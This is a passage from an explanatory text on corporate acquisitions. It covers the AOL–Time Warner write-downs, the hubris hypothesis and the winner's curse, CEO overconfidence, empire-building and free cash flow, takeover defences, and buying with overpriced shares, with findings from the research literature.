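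The company then announced two write-downs. When an acquirer pays more than the value of a target's identifiable assets, it records the excess as goodwill. If the business later proves to be worth less, the company must reduce the recorded goodwill, which is called a goodwill impairment. CNN/Money's *AOL takes $54B charge* (2002) reports a first write-down of $54 billion, which the company attributed to the fall in the market since the merger. A second, of $45.5 billion, followed in January 2003. *AOL loses $44.9 billion* (Isidore, 2003) reports that $33.5 billion of this related to the AOL division. The company's annual loss of about $99 billion was the largest any American company had reported.

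These write-downs are a misleading measure of how badly the merger went. The company recorded the purchase at the market price of the AOL shares used to pay for it, and those shares were far too expensive in January 2000. Fortune's *AOL Time Warner's new math* (2002) points out that the first write-down removed part of that overvaluation from the books. A company that had paid with the same number of cheaper shares would have had much less goodwill to write down.

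With hindsight, AOL's shareholders may have gained from the deal. If Time Warner was worth $83 billion and there were no synergies, the exchange benefited them as long as AOL alone was worth less than about $101 billion. The analyst Chuck Hill told CNN/Money (2003) that AOL had used "highly inflated stock to purchase hard assets". O'Reilly's *Deals from Hell* reports that the exchange had no collar, a clause that limits the effect of share-price changes before closing. Time Warner's shareholders therefore bore much of the collapse. Fortune's *Want to see real currency swings* (2011) calculated that what they had received for each share was worth $28.71 by February 2011.

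So investors may initially have confused the winners with the losers. AOL's shares fell and Time Warner's rose because investors still thought AOL's share price was roughly right.

### Deals with large gains

Large gains are nearly as common as large losses, though they get less attention. *Large Wealth Creation in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2012) covers 8,166 American deals from 1995 to 2010. Acquirers gained at least $500 million (in 2010 dollars) in 451 of them and lost at least that much in 545. More than half of each group dated from 1998 to 2001, so the boom produced unusually many large gains as well as large losses.

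Acquirers in the two groups were about the same size, but those with large gains had bought smaller companies. Their median purchase cost $444 million, compared with just over $1 billion in the large-loss group. They paid similar premiums, and their targets' shares rose by more, so their gains don't seem to have come from negotiating better terms. About 10 percent of the large-gain deals were for companies in an industry that supplied the acquirer's own, compared with 7 percent of the large-loss deals.

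The study attributes the gains to synergies, especially when a big company bought a small business that fitted its supply chain. But gains this large are hard to explain by synergies alone. Half of the purchases cost $444 million or less, yet every acquirer gained at least $500 million, so in at least half of the deals the acquirer's value rose by more than the price of the target. For synergies alone to explain that, the target would have to be worth more than twice what the acquirer paid. Investors could equally have raised their estimate of the acquirer's own value, just as they seem to have lowered it in many large-loss deals.

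Chance must also play a larger part at this threshold. The median acquirer with a large gain was worth $24.5 billion, so a 2 percent rise was enough to count as a large gain. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, leads both lists, with 36 large gains worth $335 billion and 25 large losses worth $341 billion, which nearly cancel out. Companies with a large gain earned negative or near-zero returns, on average, on their other purchases. The study presents this as evidence that good deals are one-off events, but the same pattern would appear if many of the large gains were due to luck.

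Acquirers with large gains had an even higher Tobin's q than those with large losses. Highly valued companies therefore seem to get more extreme share-price reactions in both directions, which weakens the case that high valuations lead specifically to bad acquisitions.

### Did very large deals stop losing money?

After the financial crisis, the average reaction to very large deals turned positive. *Smart Mega-Merger Deals*, a 2017 conference paper by Alexandridis, Antypas and Travlos, covers purchases worth at least $500 million in 2015 dollars. Acquirers lost 0.36 percent on average from 1990 to 2009 and gained 2.54 percent from 2010 to 2015. The share of acquirers with a positive return was 49 percent in the 1990s, 45 percent in the 2000s and 62 percent from 2010 to 2015.

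The paper also lists the three-day returns for the ten largest deals in each period, which show whether the change extended to deals of that size.

| Ten largest deals announced in | Acquirers with a positive return | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 4 | −3.0% |
| 2000–2009 | 0 | −8.5% |
| 2010–2015 | 6 | +0.7% |

The list for 2000 to 2009 leaves out the deal between AOL and Time Warner, which would have come first. Ten deals are too few to show that the largest purchases had become profitable, but the heavy losses of the previous decade had stopped.

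Much of the improvement came from a change in the kinds of deals. Acquirers paid entirely in shares for 35 percent of these purchases in the 1990s, but for 5.5 percent after 2009. They also bought fewer listed companies. The raw improvement was 2.9 percentage points. It shrinks to 1.7 points when Alexandridis and colleagues adjust for such differences, and to 1.0 point when they compare each acquirer with itself.

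They credit better corporate governance for at least part of the rest. Independent directors held 82 percent of board seats at acquiring firms after 2009, up from about 70 percent in the previous decade, and a measure of overconfidence among chief executives had fallen. But the statistical test behind this explanation is weak. It uses the period after 2009 to predict the quality of a firm's governance, then explains returns with that prediction. Anything else that changed after the crisis, such as cheaper borrowing, could therefore look like an effect of governance. The authors acknowledge this problem and note that governance had also improved between the 1990s and the 2000s without any improvement in returns.

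The gains may not have lasted. Alexandridis and colleagues' data end in 2015, and Dessaint and colleagues found that the post-crisis improvement across deals of all sizes had largely reversed by the end of 2017. Neither study covers the largest deals of 2025 and 2026, so the claim that very large deals no longer lose money is well supported only for 2010 to 2015.

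## What does the hubris hypothesis claim, and does it hold?

The hubris hypothesis is that managers overpay for companies because they trust their own valuations too much. Later tests suggest that acquirers often overpay for listed companies, and that overconfident chief executives buy more companies and get worse reactions from investors. But hubris can't fully explain takeovers, because they usually raise the combined value of the two firms.

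### Roll's argument

The economist Richard Roll showed that takeover bids could happen even if takeovers created nothing. Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, supposed that the target's market price is correct and that the two firms would be worth no more together than apart. Ordinary mistakes would still lead to bids:

1. Managers looking for acquisitions estimate what a target is worth. Some estimates are too high and some are too low.
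2. A manager whose estimate is below the market price makes no bid, because the target's shareholders can already get more on the stock exchange.
3. A manager whose estimate is above the market price may make a bid.
4. The bids that take place therefore come from managers whose errors were on the high side.

Suppose a target is worth $100 million, which is also its market value. Three companies value it at $90 million, $100 million and $110 million. The first two don't bid. The third offers $108 million and expects to gain $2 million. Instead, the acquirer's owners lose $8 million, the target's owners gain $8 million, and the deal creates no value. The three valuations average $100 million, so the managers as a group were not too optimistic. The loss arises because only the highest estimate led to a bid.

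A manager who understood this would be suspicious of the $110 million figure. Many investors have also valued the target, and their trading has produced a price of $100 million. A manager who goes ahead must believe that they are wrong, and Roll called this confidence hubris. He thought managers would rarely learn from experience because most make only a few bids in a career, but that reason doesn't apply to companies that buy dozens of others.

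Even experts with good information make large valuation errors. *How Investment Banks’ Disagreement over Valuation Contributes to the Winner’s Curse* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes a study of investment banks that had the same confidential information about a target. On average, their estimates of its maximum value differed by about 15 percent of its pre-merger share price.

### The winner's curse

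Roll's argument is a version of the winner's curse, a problem in auctions of things worth about the same to every bidder, such as oil drilling rights. Nobody knows the true value, and whoever overestimates it most tends to win. Thaler (1988) distinguishes a severe form, in which the winner loses money, from a milder one, in which the winner makes less than expected.

Thaler describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and similar objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the winners lost about $2 on average.

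Rational bidders avoid the winner's curse by asking what the object is probably worth if their bid is the highest, and then bidding below their own estimate. They need to lower their bids further when they have more rivals. Suppose the true value is 100 and the estimates follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of three estimates will average about 108, and the highest of ten about 115.

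A takeover can have a winner's curse even with only one bidder. *Empirical Evidence of Overbidding in M&A Contests* (de Bodt, Cousin and Roll, 2016) points out that the market price already acts as a bid that the acquirer has to exceed. In the example with a standard deviation of 10, estimates above 100 average about 108.

A better-informed seller causes a similar problem. In an exercise Thaler describes, a target is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 per share to its present owners, who know the figure. The acquirer doesn't know it, but could make the company worth 50 percent more. Most people offer between $50 and $75, which seems reasonable because the company is worth $75 to the acquirer on average. But the owners will accept an offer of $60 only if their shares are worth $60 or less to them. The average value in those cases is $30 to them and $45 to the acquirer, so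 the acquirer loses $15 on average. With any positive offer, the acquirer loses a quarter of the price on average, so the best choice is not to bid.

### What hubris predicts about share prices

If hubris were the only cause of takeovers, the announcement of a bid would raise the target's share price and lower the acquirer's. Graphic Online's *Mergers and acquisitions part six* sets out two further predictions. The combined value of the two firms should fall only by deal costs such as lawyers' and bankers' fees, and the target's price should drop back if the bid fails.

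The evidence available to Roll was mixed. Jensen and Ruback's 1983 survey found a small average gain for acquirers, which doesn't fit pure hubris, but individual studies disagreed. Roll concluded that hubris explained the evidence about as well as synergy, tax savings or the replacement of poor managers at the target. That was reasonable at the time. According to de Bodt and colleagues, the studies of that period covered only a few hundred large deals. Acquirers also tend to be much bigger than their targets, which makes their losses harder to detect.

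Larger samples have since made the pure hubris hypothesis hard to defend. It predicts no combined gain for acquirers and targets, but in Andrade and colleagues' study the combined gain was positive on average. Investors must have either expected many of these deals to create value or decided that the targets had been underpriced. Roll's argument assumes that targets are not underpriced.

However, combined gains don't show that managers are free of hubris. The table shows what happens at different levels of synergy when an acquirer pays $108 million for a target worth $100 million on its own.

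| Synergy | Acquirer's owners | Target's owners | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$8 million | +$8 million | $0 |
| $5 million | −$3 million | +$8 million | +$5 million |
| $12 million | +$4 million | +$8 million | +$12 million |

With $5 million of synergy, the takeover benefits shareholders as a whole, but the acquirer has still paid too much. Even the acquirer that gains $4 million may have overpaid, for example if its managers expected $20 million of synergy and offered $108 million when $103 million would have been enough. *Bidder Hubris and Founder Targets* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) makes the general point that acquirers can overpay and still gain.

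De Bodt and colleagues take the fact that acquirers lose mainly on listed targets as support for the hubris hypothesis. If the market price is a good estimate of value, paying more is likely to be a mistake. But acquirers of private companies gain on average, even though the winner's curse might be expected to be worse there, since a bidder has no market price to check its valuation against.

### Overconfident chief executives

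In *Who makes acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2008) used how CEOs treated their own stock options as a sign of overconfidence that didn't depend on the acquisitions themselves. These options are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price, usually for up to ten years.

A CEO's job and much of the CEO's wealth depend on the company. CEOs who hold options to buy its shares at a fixed price can't sell those options or legally offset the risk by betting against the shares. Once the share price has risen far enough, it is therefore prudent to exercise the options, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate counted CEOs as overconfident if they had at least once kept an option into its final year when the shares were worth at least 40 percent more than the option's fixed price. For the median option that CEOs kept until it expired, the difference was 253 percent.

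They applied this measure to 394 large American companies from 1980 to 1994, leaving out acquisitions worth less than 5 percent of the acquirer's value.

| | Overconfident CEOs | Other CEOs |
|---|---|---|
| Company-years in the sample | 662 | 3,249 |
| Company-years with an acquisition | 108 (16%) | 343 (11%) |
| Average three-day announcement return | −0.90% | −0.12% |

Overconfident CEOs had 65 percent higher odds of making an acquisition in a given year, so their chance of making one was about one and a half times as high. Their announcement returns were 0.78 percentage points lower than those of other CEOs, and the gap grew to 1.12 points when Malmendier and Tate adjusted for the form of payment, the CEO's shareholdings and other features. Bids that CEOs made after they had held an option too long did even worse, with an average loss of 1.6 percent. Investors may have learned to distrust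 these CEOs.

Overconfident CEOs made up 10.8 percent of CEOs but accounted for 44 percent of the value that acquirers lost around announcements. However, they accounted for about a quarter of the company-years with acquisitions, and they lost only $7.7 million more per bid than other CEOs. The study is good evidence that overconfidence makes a difference, but its data end in 1994, so it can't show how much of the huge losses of the late 1990s came from overconfidence.

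Good inside information doesn't seem to explain why the CEOs kept their options, because holding them should then have been profitable. Malmendier and Tate calculated that, on average, the CEOs would have earned slightly more by exercising their options one to five years earlier and investing in the S&P 500 index of large companies. A taste for risk doesn't explain the results well either, since a CEO who merely tolerated risk would have no reason to choose bad deals. Malmendier and Tate also got similar results when they classified CEOs by whether the press called them "confident" or "optimistic" rather than "cautious" or "frugal".

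The more detailed predictions have weaker support. An overconfident CEO overrates the company's existing business as well as its acquisitions, and so thinks investors underprice its shares. Paying for a target with those shares then seems expensive, so overconfidence should matter most in companies with plenty of cash. Overconfidence raised the odds of an acquisition by 97 percent in cash-rich companies and by 55 percent in the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

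Overconfidence doesn't always lead to overpayment, either. In an earlier version of the paper, Malmendier and Tate (2004) modelled an auction in which the winner pays just enough to beat the next bidder. Suppose a target is worth $100 million alone and would bring $10 million of synergy, but an overconfident CEO expects $30 million and would pay up to $130 million. If the strongest rival stops at $105 million, the CEO wins at about that price and the acquirer gains $5 million. If the rival stops at $120 million, the acquirer loses $10 million. The CEO's error costs shareholders money only when a rival, or a target holding out for more, pushes the price above $110 million.

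### Do bidders offer too much?

Varaiya and Ferris (1987), in *Overpaying in Corporate Takeovers*, studied 96 acquisitions completed between 1974 and 1983. On average, the winning bidder paid a premium larger than the market's estimate of the gain from the takeover. The acquirers' shares also did significantly worse than expected from 20 days before the announcement to 100 days after it.

Thirty years after his original paper, Roll returned to the question with Eric de Bodt and Jean-Gabriel Cousin. Their test depends on a trade-off. A higher offer is more likely to succeed, but leaves the acquirer with less if it does. The expected profit is

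expected profit = P × (S − B) + (1 − P) × C

where P is the chance of success, S is the synergy, B is the premium and C is the change in the acquirer's value if the bid fails. C may be negative, for example because a rival gets the target instead. Here is an invented case with a synergy of $30 million and no cost of failure.

| Premium | Chance of success | Gain if the bid succeeds | Expected profit |
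|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 40% | $20 million | $8 million |
| $15 million | 60% | $15 million | $9 million |
| $20 million | 70% | $10 million | $7 million |
| $25 million | 75% | $5 million | $3.75 million |

Of these premiums, $15 million gives the acquirer the highest expected profit. A bidder who offers $25 million has bid too much, even though the acquirer still gains if the deal goes through. At the best premium, a slightly higher or lower offer would barely change the expected profit. So if expected profits fall as premiums rise from their actual level, bidders are offering too much.

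De Bodt and colleagues applied this test to 1,935 completed purchases of one listed American company by another between 1994 and 2014. Nobody can observe a bid's chance of success, so they estimated it from features such as the target's size, the premium and the form of payment. They measured the profit as the acquirer's announcement return divided by that chance. They found that the average bidder offered too much, and the result was significant at the 1 percent level in most versions of the test.

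Unlike simpler tests, this method uses only the relationship between premiums and returns, so it isn't biased by bad news about the acquirer that lowers every return by the same amount. But a company with a failing business might offer a high premium out of desperation. If the bid also alerts investors to its troubles, the share price will fall and the premium will look more wasteful than it was. De Bodt and colleagues still found overbidding among deals that seemed to reveal little private information, which makes this explanation less likely.

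The researchers have weaker evidence that hubris caused the overbidding. Overbidding was worse at companies whose CEOs were harder to remove, which suggests conflicts of interest. To measure narcissism, the researchers compared how often CEOs said "I" and "we". Narcissistic CEOs seemed to overbid more, but with only 174 deals this could be chance. The researchers also tested 545 failed bids and did not find overbidding. This fits the winner's curse, since bidders who allow for it should lose more often to those who don't. But the smaller sample also makes overbidding harder to detect, and the researchers call this evidence indirect.

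### Winners and losers of bidding contests

It is hard to know how an acquirer would have done without its acquisition. In *Winning by Losing*, Malmendier, Moretti and Peters (2018) estimated this using close contests between companies bidding for the same target. How the loser did afterwards suggests how the winner might have done if it had lost.

In the three years before the contests, the winners' and losers' shares performed almost the same. The two groups also had similar profitability and valuations relative to their assets. Over the three years after the merger, the losers' shares outperformed the winners' by 24 percent.

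In the 2016 working-paper version, Malmendier and colleagues studied 112 winners and 121 losers among listed American companies that made competing public bids between 1985 and 2012. They left out white knights, friendly bidders that step in to rescue a target from an unwelcome bidder, because these may differ from the others. In 72 contests outside the United States, winners fell behind losers by about 14 percent.

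A gap of 24 percent is surprisingly large, because the average target cost 24 percent of the winner's book assets. A winner whose shares were worth about as much as those assets would have to lose the entire purchase price to fall that far behind. Overpayment alone is unlikely to cause such a loss, so the mergers may also have damaged the winners' existing businesses. Winners ended up with considerably more debt than losers, which could be part of the reason.

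The result depends heavily on whether the losers are a fair comparison. Over the long run, the winners' shares did about as well as ordinary benchmarks predicted, and the gap appeared because the losers' shares did much better. Malmendier and colleagues infer that the winners would have done as well as the losers if they had not merged. But a bidder that drops out when the price gets too high may have more disciplined managers, and might have pulled ahead anyway. Winners and losers were closely matched before the contests, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

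The pattern of losses only partly fits the hubris hypothesis. Winning bidders that paid cash fell behind by 56 percent, and those that paid in shares by 20 percent. This would make sense if overconfident CEOs preferred cash, but the difference could be due to chance. The winner's curse also predicts larger losses when there are more bidders, but the researchers found no reliable sign of that. Boone and Mulherin didn't find one either in a 2008 study, which also counted companies that had competed in private before any public offer.

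Investors didn't foresee the losses. The winners' announcement returns were slightly negative on average, but this could have been due to chance, and lower returns did not predict worse results over the next three years. The sample contains only contested takeovers, so the same may not be true of acquisitions in general.

### An error of judgement

Two CEOs could each pay $108 million for a target worth $100 million, with no synergy. One believes the target is worth $110 million and expects to make shareholders $2 million richer. The other knows it is worth $100 million but wants to run a bigger company. Shareholders lose $8 million in both cases, so the share-price reaction can't distinguish hubris from empire-building.

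Only the second CEO is building an empire, since the first is trying to serve the shareholders and has made a mistake. Asking them about their intentions may not help tell them apart, because both would say the deal is good for shareholders, though only the first would be sincere.

The distinction matters for preventing bad deals. Giving CEOs more shares should discourage empire-building, but it does little to stop a CEO who expects the deal to raise the share price. Malmendier and Tate conclude that overconfidence makes independent directors more important, because someone else must question the CEO's valuation. They add that heavy debt may also restrain overconfident CEOs, who would then have to pay for further acquisitions with shares they consider undervalued.

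## When does a falling share price point to empire-building?

A fall in the acquirer's share price most strongly suggests empire-building when the company has more cash than good uses for it, buys outside its own industry, and has managers who are hard to remove. Researchers have found worse reactions in each of these cases, but others have since disputed several of the results. The main rival explanation is that investors are marking down the acquirer's overpriced shares. If so, the price can fall even when the deal helps the acquirer's owners.

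### Jensen's free cash flow theory

Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash a company has left after funding every project with a positive NPV. Suppose a cigarette maker takes in $1 billion a year and its good projects cost $300 million. The other $700 million is free cash flow, and the owners would do best if the company paid it out through dividends or share buybacks. But that would leave the managers with less to control, and the next time they need money, they may have to ask investors and explain what it is for. Jensen expected many managers to spend the cash on growth instead.

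Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which left oil companies rich in cash. Consumption then fell, so the industry needed to shrink, but it kept spending heavily on exploration even though the average return was below the cost of capital. Jensen cites a study by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella, who found that oil companies' shares tended to fall when they announced more spending on exploration and to rise when they announced less. Industrial companies' shares reacted to investment plans in the opposite way. Exploration involves no takeover premium and no payment in shares, so neither can explain the falls in oil companies' shares.

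The theory makes several predictions about acquisitions:

- Companies with large free cash flows and unused borrowing power should make worse acquisitions than others.
- In a shrinking industry, buying a competitor should work better than buying into a new business, because a merger of competitors can close surplus capacity.
- Debt should improve managers' decisions, because interest payments leave them less to spend.
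- Purchases with cash or borrowed money should create more value than purchases with shares, because they take money out of the managers' hands and give it to the target's owners.

However, the theory doesn't always predict a fall in the acquirer's share price. Suppose investors expect the cigarette maker to spend its $700 million on factories that will be worth only $500 million. The share price already reflects a loss of $200 million. If the company then announces that it will instead spend the money on a business worth $600 million, the deal has an NPV of minus $100 million, but the company's market value rises by $100 million because investors had expected it to lose $200 million.

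### Which purchases do investors dislike?

Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1990), in *Do Managerial Objectives Drive Bad Acquisitions?*, looked for deals that would appeal to managers more than to owners. In 326 American acquisitions from 1975 to 1987, acquirers had lower and mostly negative returns when they diversified into a new industry, bought a fast-growing company, or had managers who had performed poorly before the deal.

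Diversification fits the empire-building account because managers and shareholders face different risks. A chief executive's job depends on one company, so it is safer if that company operates in several industries. Shareholders can spread their risk more cheaply by buying shares in several companies. A fast-growing target appeals to managers who want a larger firm soon, even if its price already reflects the growth. The result for poor managers is harder to interpret, since managers who run their own business badly may simply be bad at choosing acquisitions too. Morck and colleagues say only that managers' objectives "may" drive these acquisitions.

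In event studies, John Matsusaka and, separately, Glenn Hubbard and Darius Palia found that investors welcomed diversifying acquisitions during the conglomerate boom of the 1960s. Managers presumably wanted safe jobs then too, so that alone can't explain why investors later reacted worse. A fall in the acquirer's share price after a diversifying purchase may reflect what investors think of conglomerates at the time.

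### Cash without good projects

Lang, Walkling and Stulz (1991) tested Jensen's theory more directly in *A Test of the Free Cash Flow Hypothesis*. They studied successful tender offers and used Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with its recorded assets, to judge whether the acquirer had good projects of its own. Among acquirers with a low q, those with more cash flow had lower announcement returns, but cash flow made no reliable difference among those with a high q.

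This is close to what Jensen predicted, because cash seemed to do harm only at companies without good uses for it. Hubris alone wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, since overconfident managers can waste money at promising companies too. But a low q can also mean investors already think poorly of the managers, so Lang and colleagues may have identified badly run companies as well as companies short of good projects.

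Later support for the free cash flow theory is narrower. Delcoure and Hunsader (2006), in *Value Creation of Cash Mergers*, examined listed companies that bought other listed companies for cash. The acquirer's return depended mainly on whether the two firms were in related industries, and the results supported the theory only for purchases of unrelated businesses.

In 1999, Jarrad Harford extended the theory from cash flow to companies' accumulated cash. He studied 487 acquisitions from 1977 to 1993 and found that cash-rich companies were more likely to make acquisitions and had lower announcement returns when they did. Oler (2007), in *Does acquirer cash level predict post-acquisition returns?*, found that cash-rich acquirers also had lower share returns and operating returns after the acquisition. He concluded that investors had recognized only part of the problem at the announcement.

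Lie and Liu repeated Harford's test in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions* (2018), using 2,785 purchases of listed companies from 1985 to 2015. They also found that acquirers with more cash had lower returns, but the pattern differed by form of payment. The table's third column shows how much lower the return was when cash made up 10 percentage points more of the acquirer's assets, after adjusting for size, debt and other features.

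| Payment | Average acquirer return | Effect of 10 points more cash | Could the effect be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | +1.0% | −0.04 points | Yes |
| Shares | −2.8% | −0.61 points | Very unlikely |
| Both | −2.1% | −0.41 points | Yes |

The effect was clearest when companies kept their cash and paid in shares. If managers were wasting their companies' cash, it should have been clearest when they spent it. Lie and Liu attribute the pattern to investors concluding that a company with plenty of cash would pay in shares only if the shares were overpriced.

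Lie and Liu also found no sign that cash-rich companies were more likely to make acquisitions, or that their profitability suffered afterwards, which conflicts with Oler's finding. Measures of later profitability depend heavily on the choice of comparison companies. When Lie and Liu changed theirs, the effect of cash on acquirers' later profitability went from positive to none.

These results weaken the case against cash-rich acquirers in general, but they don't settle whether Jensen was right. A drug company with a large bank balance and many promising projects may have no free cash flow in his sense. Lie and Liu adjusted for the acquirer's valuation but, unlike Lang and colleagues, didn't test whether cash had a different effect at companies with poor prospects. Empire-building also doesn't require cash. Lie and Liu give the example of WorldCom, a telecommunications company that grew by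 using its shares to buy other companies.

### Managers who are hard to remove

A manager who destroys value risks losing the company to a hostile bidder. Takeover defences reduce that risk, so managers who want growth for its own sake should make worse deals when their companies have more defences. One common defence is a staggered board, on which only some directors come up for election each year, so a hostile bidder can't replace the whole board in a single vote.

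In *Corporate Governance and Acquirer Returns*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2005) tested this on 3,333 acquisitions that 1,268 American companies made between 1990 and 2003. They counted how many of 24 defences each acquirer had and measured returns over five days.

- Each additional defence reduced the acquirer's return by about 0.1 percentage points. A company with ten more defences than another would therefore have a return about 1 point lower, which is large compared with the average return of 0.2 percent.
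- Among the six defences that legal scholars considered most important, each additional one reduced the return by about 0.33 points.
- Acquirers with staggered boards had returns about 0.5 points lower, a loss of nearly $30 million for the average acquirer.

One objection is that managers planning bad acquisitions may put up defences first. Masulis and colleagues therefore looked separately at companies listed since before 1990. Most of these companies' defences were probably years old by the time of the deal, and the result still held. It also held after adjusting for the company's earlier operating performance, in case bad managers both adopt more defences and choose worse deals.

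Masulis and colleagues think the results support the view that protected managers are more likely to build empires. They also found that returns were better for acquirers in more competitive industries and for those whose chief executive did not also chair the board, which suggests that discipline matters.

For 2,522 of the deals, the researchers had data on how much of the CEO's wealth and pay depended on the share price, and none of these measures helped to explain the acquirer's return. This fits poorly with empire-building, because a larger stake should restrain empire-builders, though not overconfident CEOs. The effect of takeover defences doesn't show whether empire-building or overconfidence is responsible, because weak discipline can leave either unchecked.

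The effect itself is also in dispute. Carline and Gogineni (2021), in *Antitakeover provisions and investment in mergers and acquisitions*, point out that companies tend to add takeover defences before they start buying other companies. To isolate differences in defences that had nothing to do with a company's own plans, they used an instrumental variable, predicting each company's defences from those that a large group of distantly connected firms had at least three years earlier.

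Carline and Gogineni's data on American companies from 1993 to 2012 showed no benefit from takeover defences in an ordinary comparison. When they used the instrumental variable, the relationship reversed, and companies with more defences made fewer but better acquisitions. The improvement appeared only in purchases within the acquirer's own industry, which leave the CEO's job and wealth more exposed to that industry. They think that protection from takeover makes cautious managers more willing to make risky but worthwhile purchases.

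The reversal depends on their choice of instrument. When they instead used the average defences of firms incorporated in the same state, as an earlier researcher had, the results moved back towards those of the ordinary comparison. They have good reasons to prefer their own instrument, because companies in one state share laws and other influences that could affect acquisitions directly. But a result that changes with the instrument is too weak to show that defences improve acquisitions, though it does make it hard to maintain that defences cause empire-building.

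*Do Poorly Governed Acquirers Transfer Wealth to Targets in Cross-Border Acquisitions?* reports that American companies with more takeover defences paid higher premiums for foreign targets, which suggests overpayment. Yet their announcement returns in these deals were higher than those of other acquirers.

Even if Masulis and colleagues are right about the average effect, it is weak evidence about any single deal. In their first set of estimates, takeover defences and all the other features they included together explained only about 5 percent of the variation in acquirers' returns.

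### Pay after a bad deal

Harford and Li also found that in the years after a merger, CEOs' wealth still rose when the shares did well but no longer fell when they did badly, because the CEOs had received new grants of shares and options.

Suppose a CEO is considering a merger that is equally likely to raise the value of the CEO's shares by $5 million or reduce it by $10 million. On average, the CEO would lose $2.5 million. If the board will make up any loss with new grants, the CEO gains $2.5 million on average, while the other shareholders still bear their losses in full. A CEO who expects those grants therefore has a reason to make the deal even without believing it will benefit shareholders.

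At acquirers with stronger boards, poor company performance still reduced the CEO's pay. A fall in the share price is therefore stronger evidence of empire-building at a company whose board has a record of making up its CEO's losses.

Bebchuk, Cremers and Peyer (2009) found a related pattern in the deals that Masulis and colleagues had collected. When the CEO received a larger share of the top executives' total pay, the acquirer's announcement return was lower and more likely to be negative. A large share could be a sign that the board can't control the CEO. Such a CEO might build an empire, or might just make mistakes that nobody is willing to point out.

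The evidence on pay can't rule out hubris, since overconfident CEOs would also receive the new grants.

### Comparing the gains on both sides

In 1993, Elazar Berkovitch and M. P. Narayanan proposed a way to tell motives apart by looking at the target's gain as well as the acquirer's. They asked whether targets gain more in the takeovers that create more value in total. The answer should depend on why the acquirers are buying:

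- **Synergy.** The two sides bargain over the extra value, so the target gets more when there is more to share. The correlation between the target's gain and the total gain should be positive.
- **Self-interest.** The acquirer's managers want the deal for their own benefit, and the target's owners can charge them for it. The more the managers want it, the more value they will destroy to get it and the more the target can demand. The correlation should be negative.
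- **Hubris.** The takeover creates nothing, so the premium is just a transfer caused by the acquirer's mistake. A bigger mistake means a bigger gain for the target and an equal loss for the acquirer. The total stays near zero, so the correlation should too.

These invented deals illustrate the three patterns, with gains in millions of dollars.

| Motive | Target's gain | Acquirer's gain | Total gain |
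|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy, small deal | +5 | +5 | +10 |
| Synergy, large deal | +15 | +15 | +30 |
| Self-interest, mild | +5 | −10 | −5 |
| Self-interest, severe | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Hubris, small mistake | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| Hubris, large mistake | +15 | −15 | 0 |

Berkovitch and Narayanan found a positive correlation among takeovers that raised the two firms' combined value and a negative one among those that lowered it. According to *Motives for Domestic and Cross-border Acquisitions*, they concluded that synergy was the most common motive, with some evidence of hubris and self-interest. Seth, Song and Pettit reached the same conclusion in a 2000 study of cross-border acquisitions.

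The test is clever because it uses information that the acquirer's return leaves out, but its results can be interpreted in other ways. A correlation near zero may only mean that ordinary movements in a large acquirer's share price have obscured the total gain, which would make synergy or self-interest look like hubris. A mixture of good deals and self-interested ones could also produce this result.

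Splitting the sample by whether the total gain was positive or negative creates another problem if gains are measured in dollars. Large takeovers tend to bring large gains to the target's owners, and they also produce the biggest changes in combined value, up or down. Size alone could therefore make the target's gain correlate positively with the total gain among successful deals and negatively among unsuccessful ones. Self-interest also predicts the negative correlation, so finding one doesn't prove that self-interest was the cause.

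### Buying with overpriced shares

In 2003, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny proposed that managers who know their company's shares are overpriced can use them to buy a less overpriced company before the price comes down. Such an acquisition could be a good decision even if the acquirer's share price falls.

Suppose an acquirer has 100 million shares that trade at $100 each but are really worth $60. It offers 25 million new shares for a target worth $2 billion. At the market price, the offer is worth $2.5 billion, a premium of 25 percent. If there is no synergy, the merged company is really worth $6 billion plus $2 billion, or $64 for each of its 125 million shares. The acquirer's long-term owners have gained $4 a share at the expense of the target's owners.

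But the offer also makes investors suspect that the shares are overpriced. If the price drops to $90, the announcement return is minus 10 percent. An economist who treats that return as the value of the deal will conclude that the managers lost shareholders $1 billion, when they actually made shareholders $400 million.

The target's owners would do badly if they kept the new shares, so Shleifer and Vishny have to explain why the target accepts. They argue that its managers have a shorter horizon. A manager who can sell at $90 soon after the merger doesn't mind that the shares are really worth $64.

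The theory is difficult to test because overpriced shares should fall in the long run with or without an acquisition, so poor returns after a purchase don't show that the purchase was a mistake. Savor and Lu, in *Do Stock Mergers Create Value for Acquirers?* (2009), looked for companies that had tried and failed to buy another company with shares, to see what would have happened without the deal.

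Savor and Lu collected American bids for listed companies from 1978 to 2003, of which 1,773 succeeded and 355 failed. Some failures were unsuitable for the comparison. If targets reject offers because they think the acquirers' shares are overpriced, for example, the failed group will contain the most overpriced acquirers. They therefore read news reports on every failed bid and picked out those that had ended for an unrelated reason, such as a regulator's objection, a rival offer or unexpected trouble at the target. They did not always accept the official explanation: regulators appeared to have stopped the toy maker Mattel's 1996 bid for its competitor Hasbro, but Hasbro had encouraged their scrutiny, so the bid was counted as a rejection.

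Companies whose share offers failed did worse afterwards than those whose offers succeeded, by 13.6 percent after one year, 22.2 percent after two and 31.2 percent after three. The gap was wider for highly valued acquirers, as the theory predicts. Acquirers that had offered cash did no worse when their bids failed, so failure is unlikely to have harmed companies in some other way.

Part of the gap could come from synergies that the failed acquirers missed. To exclude these, Savor and Lu estimated how each failed acquirer would have done if it had owned a company like its target, with no synergy. The combination would have returned up to 11.8 percent more over three years than the acquirer did alone. This smaller figure is the better estimate of how much owners gain when their company buys with overpriced shares.

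The acquirers' share prices rose when their share offers collapsed but later lagged. If the deals would have helped the acquirers' shareholders, investors were wrong to welcome the collapse. But some of the rise may have come from traders who had bet on the merger by selling the acquirer's shares short and now had to buy them back.

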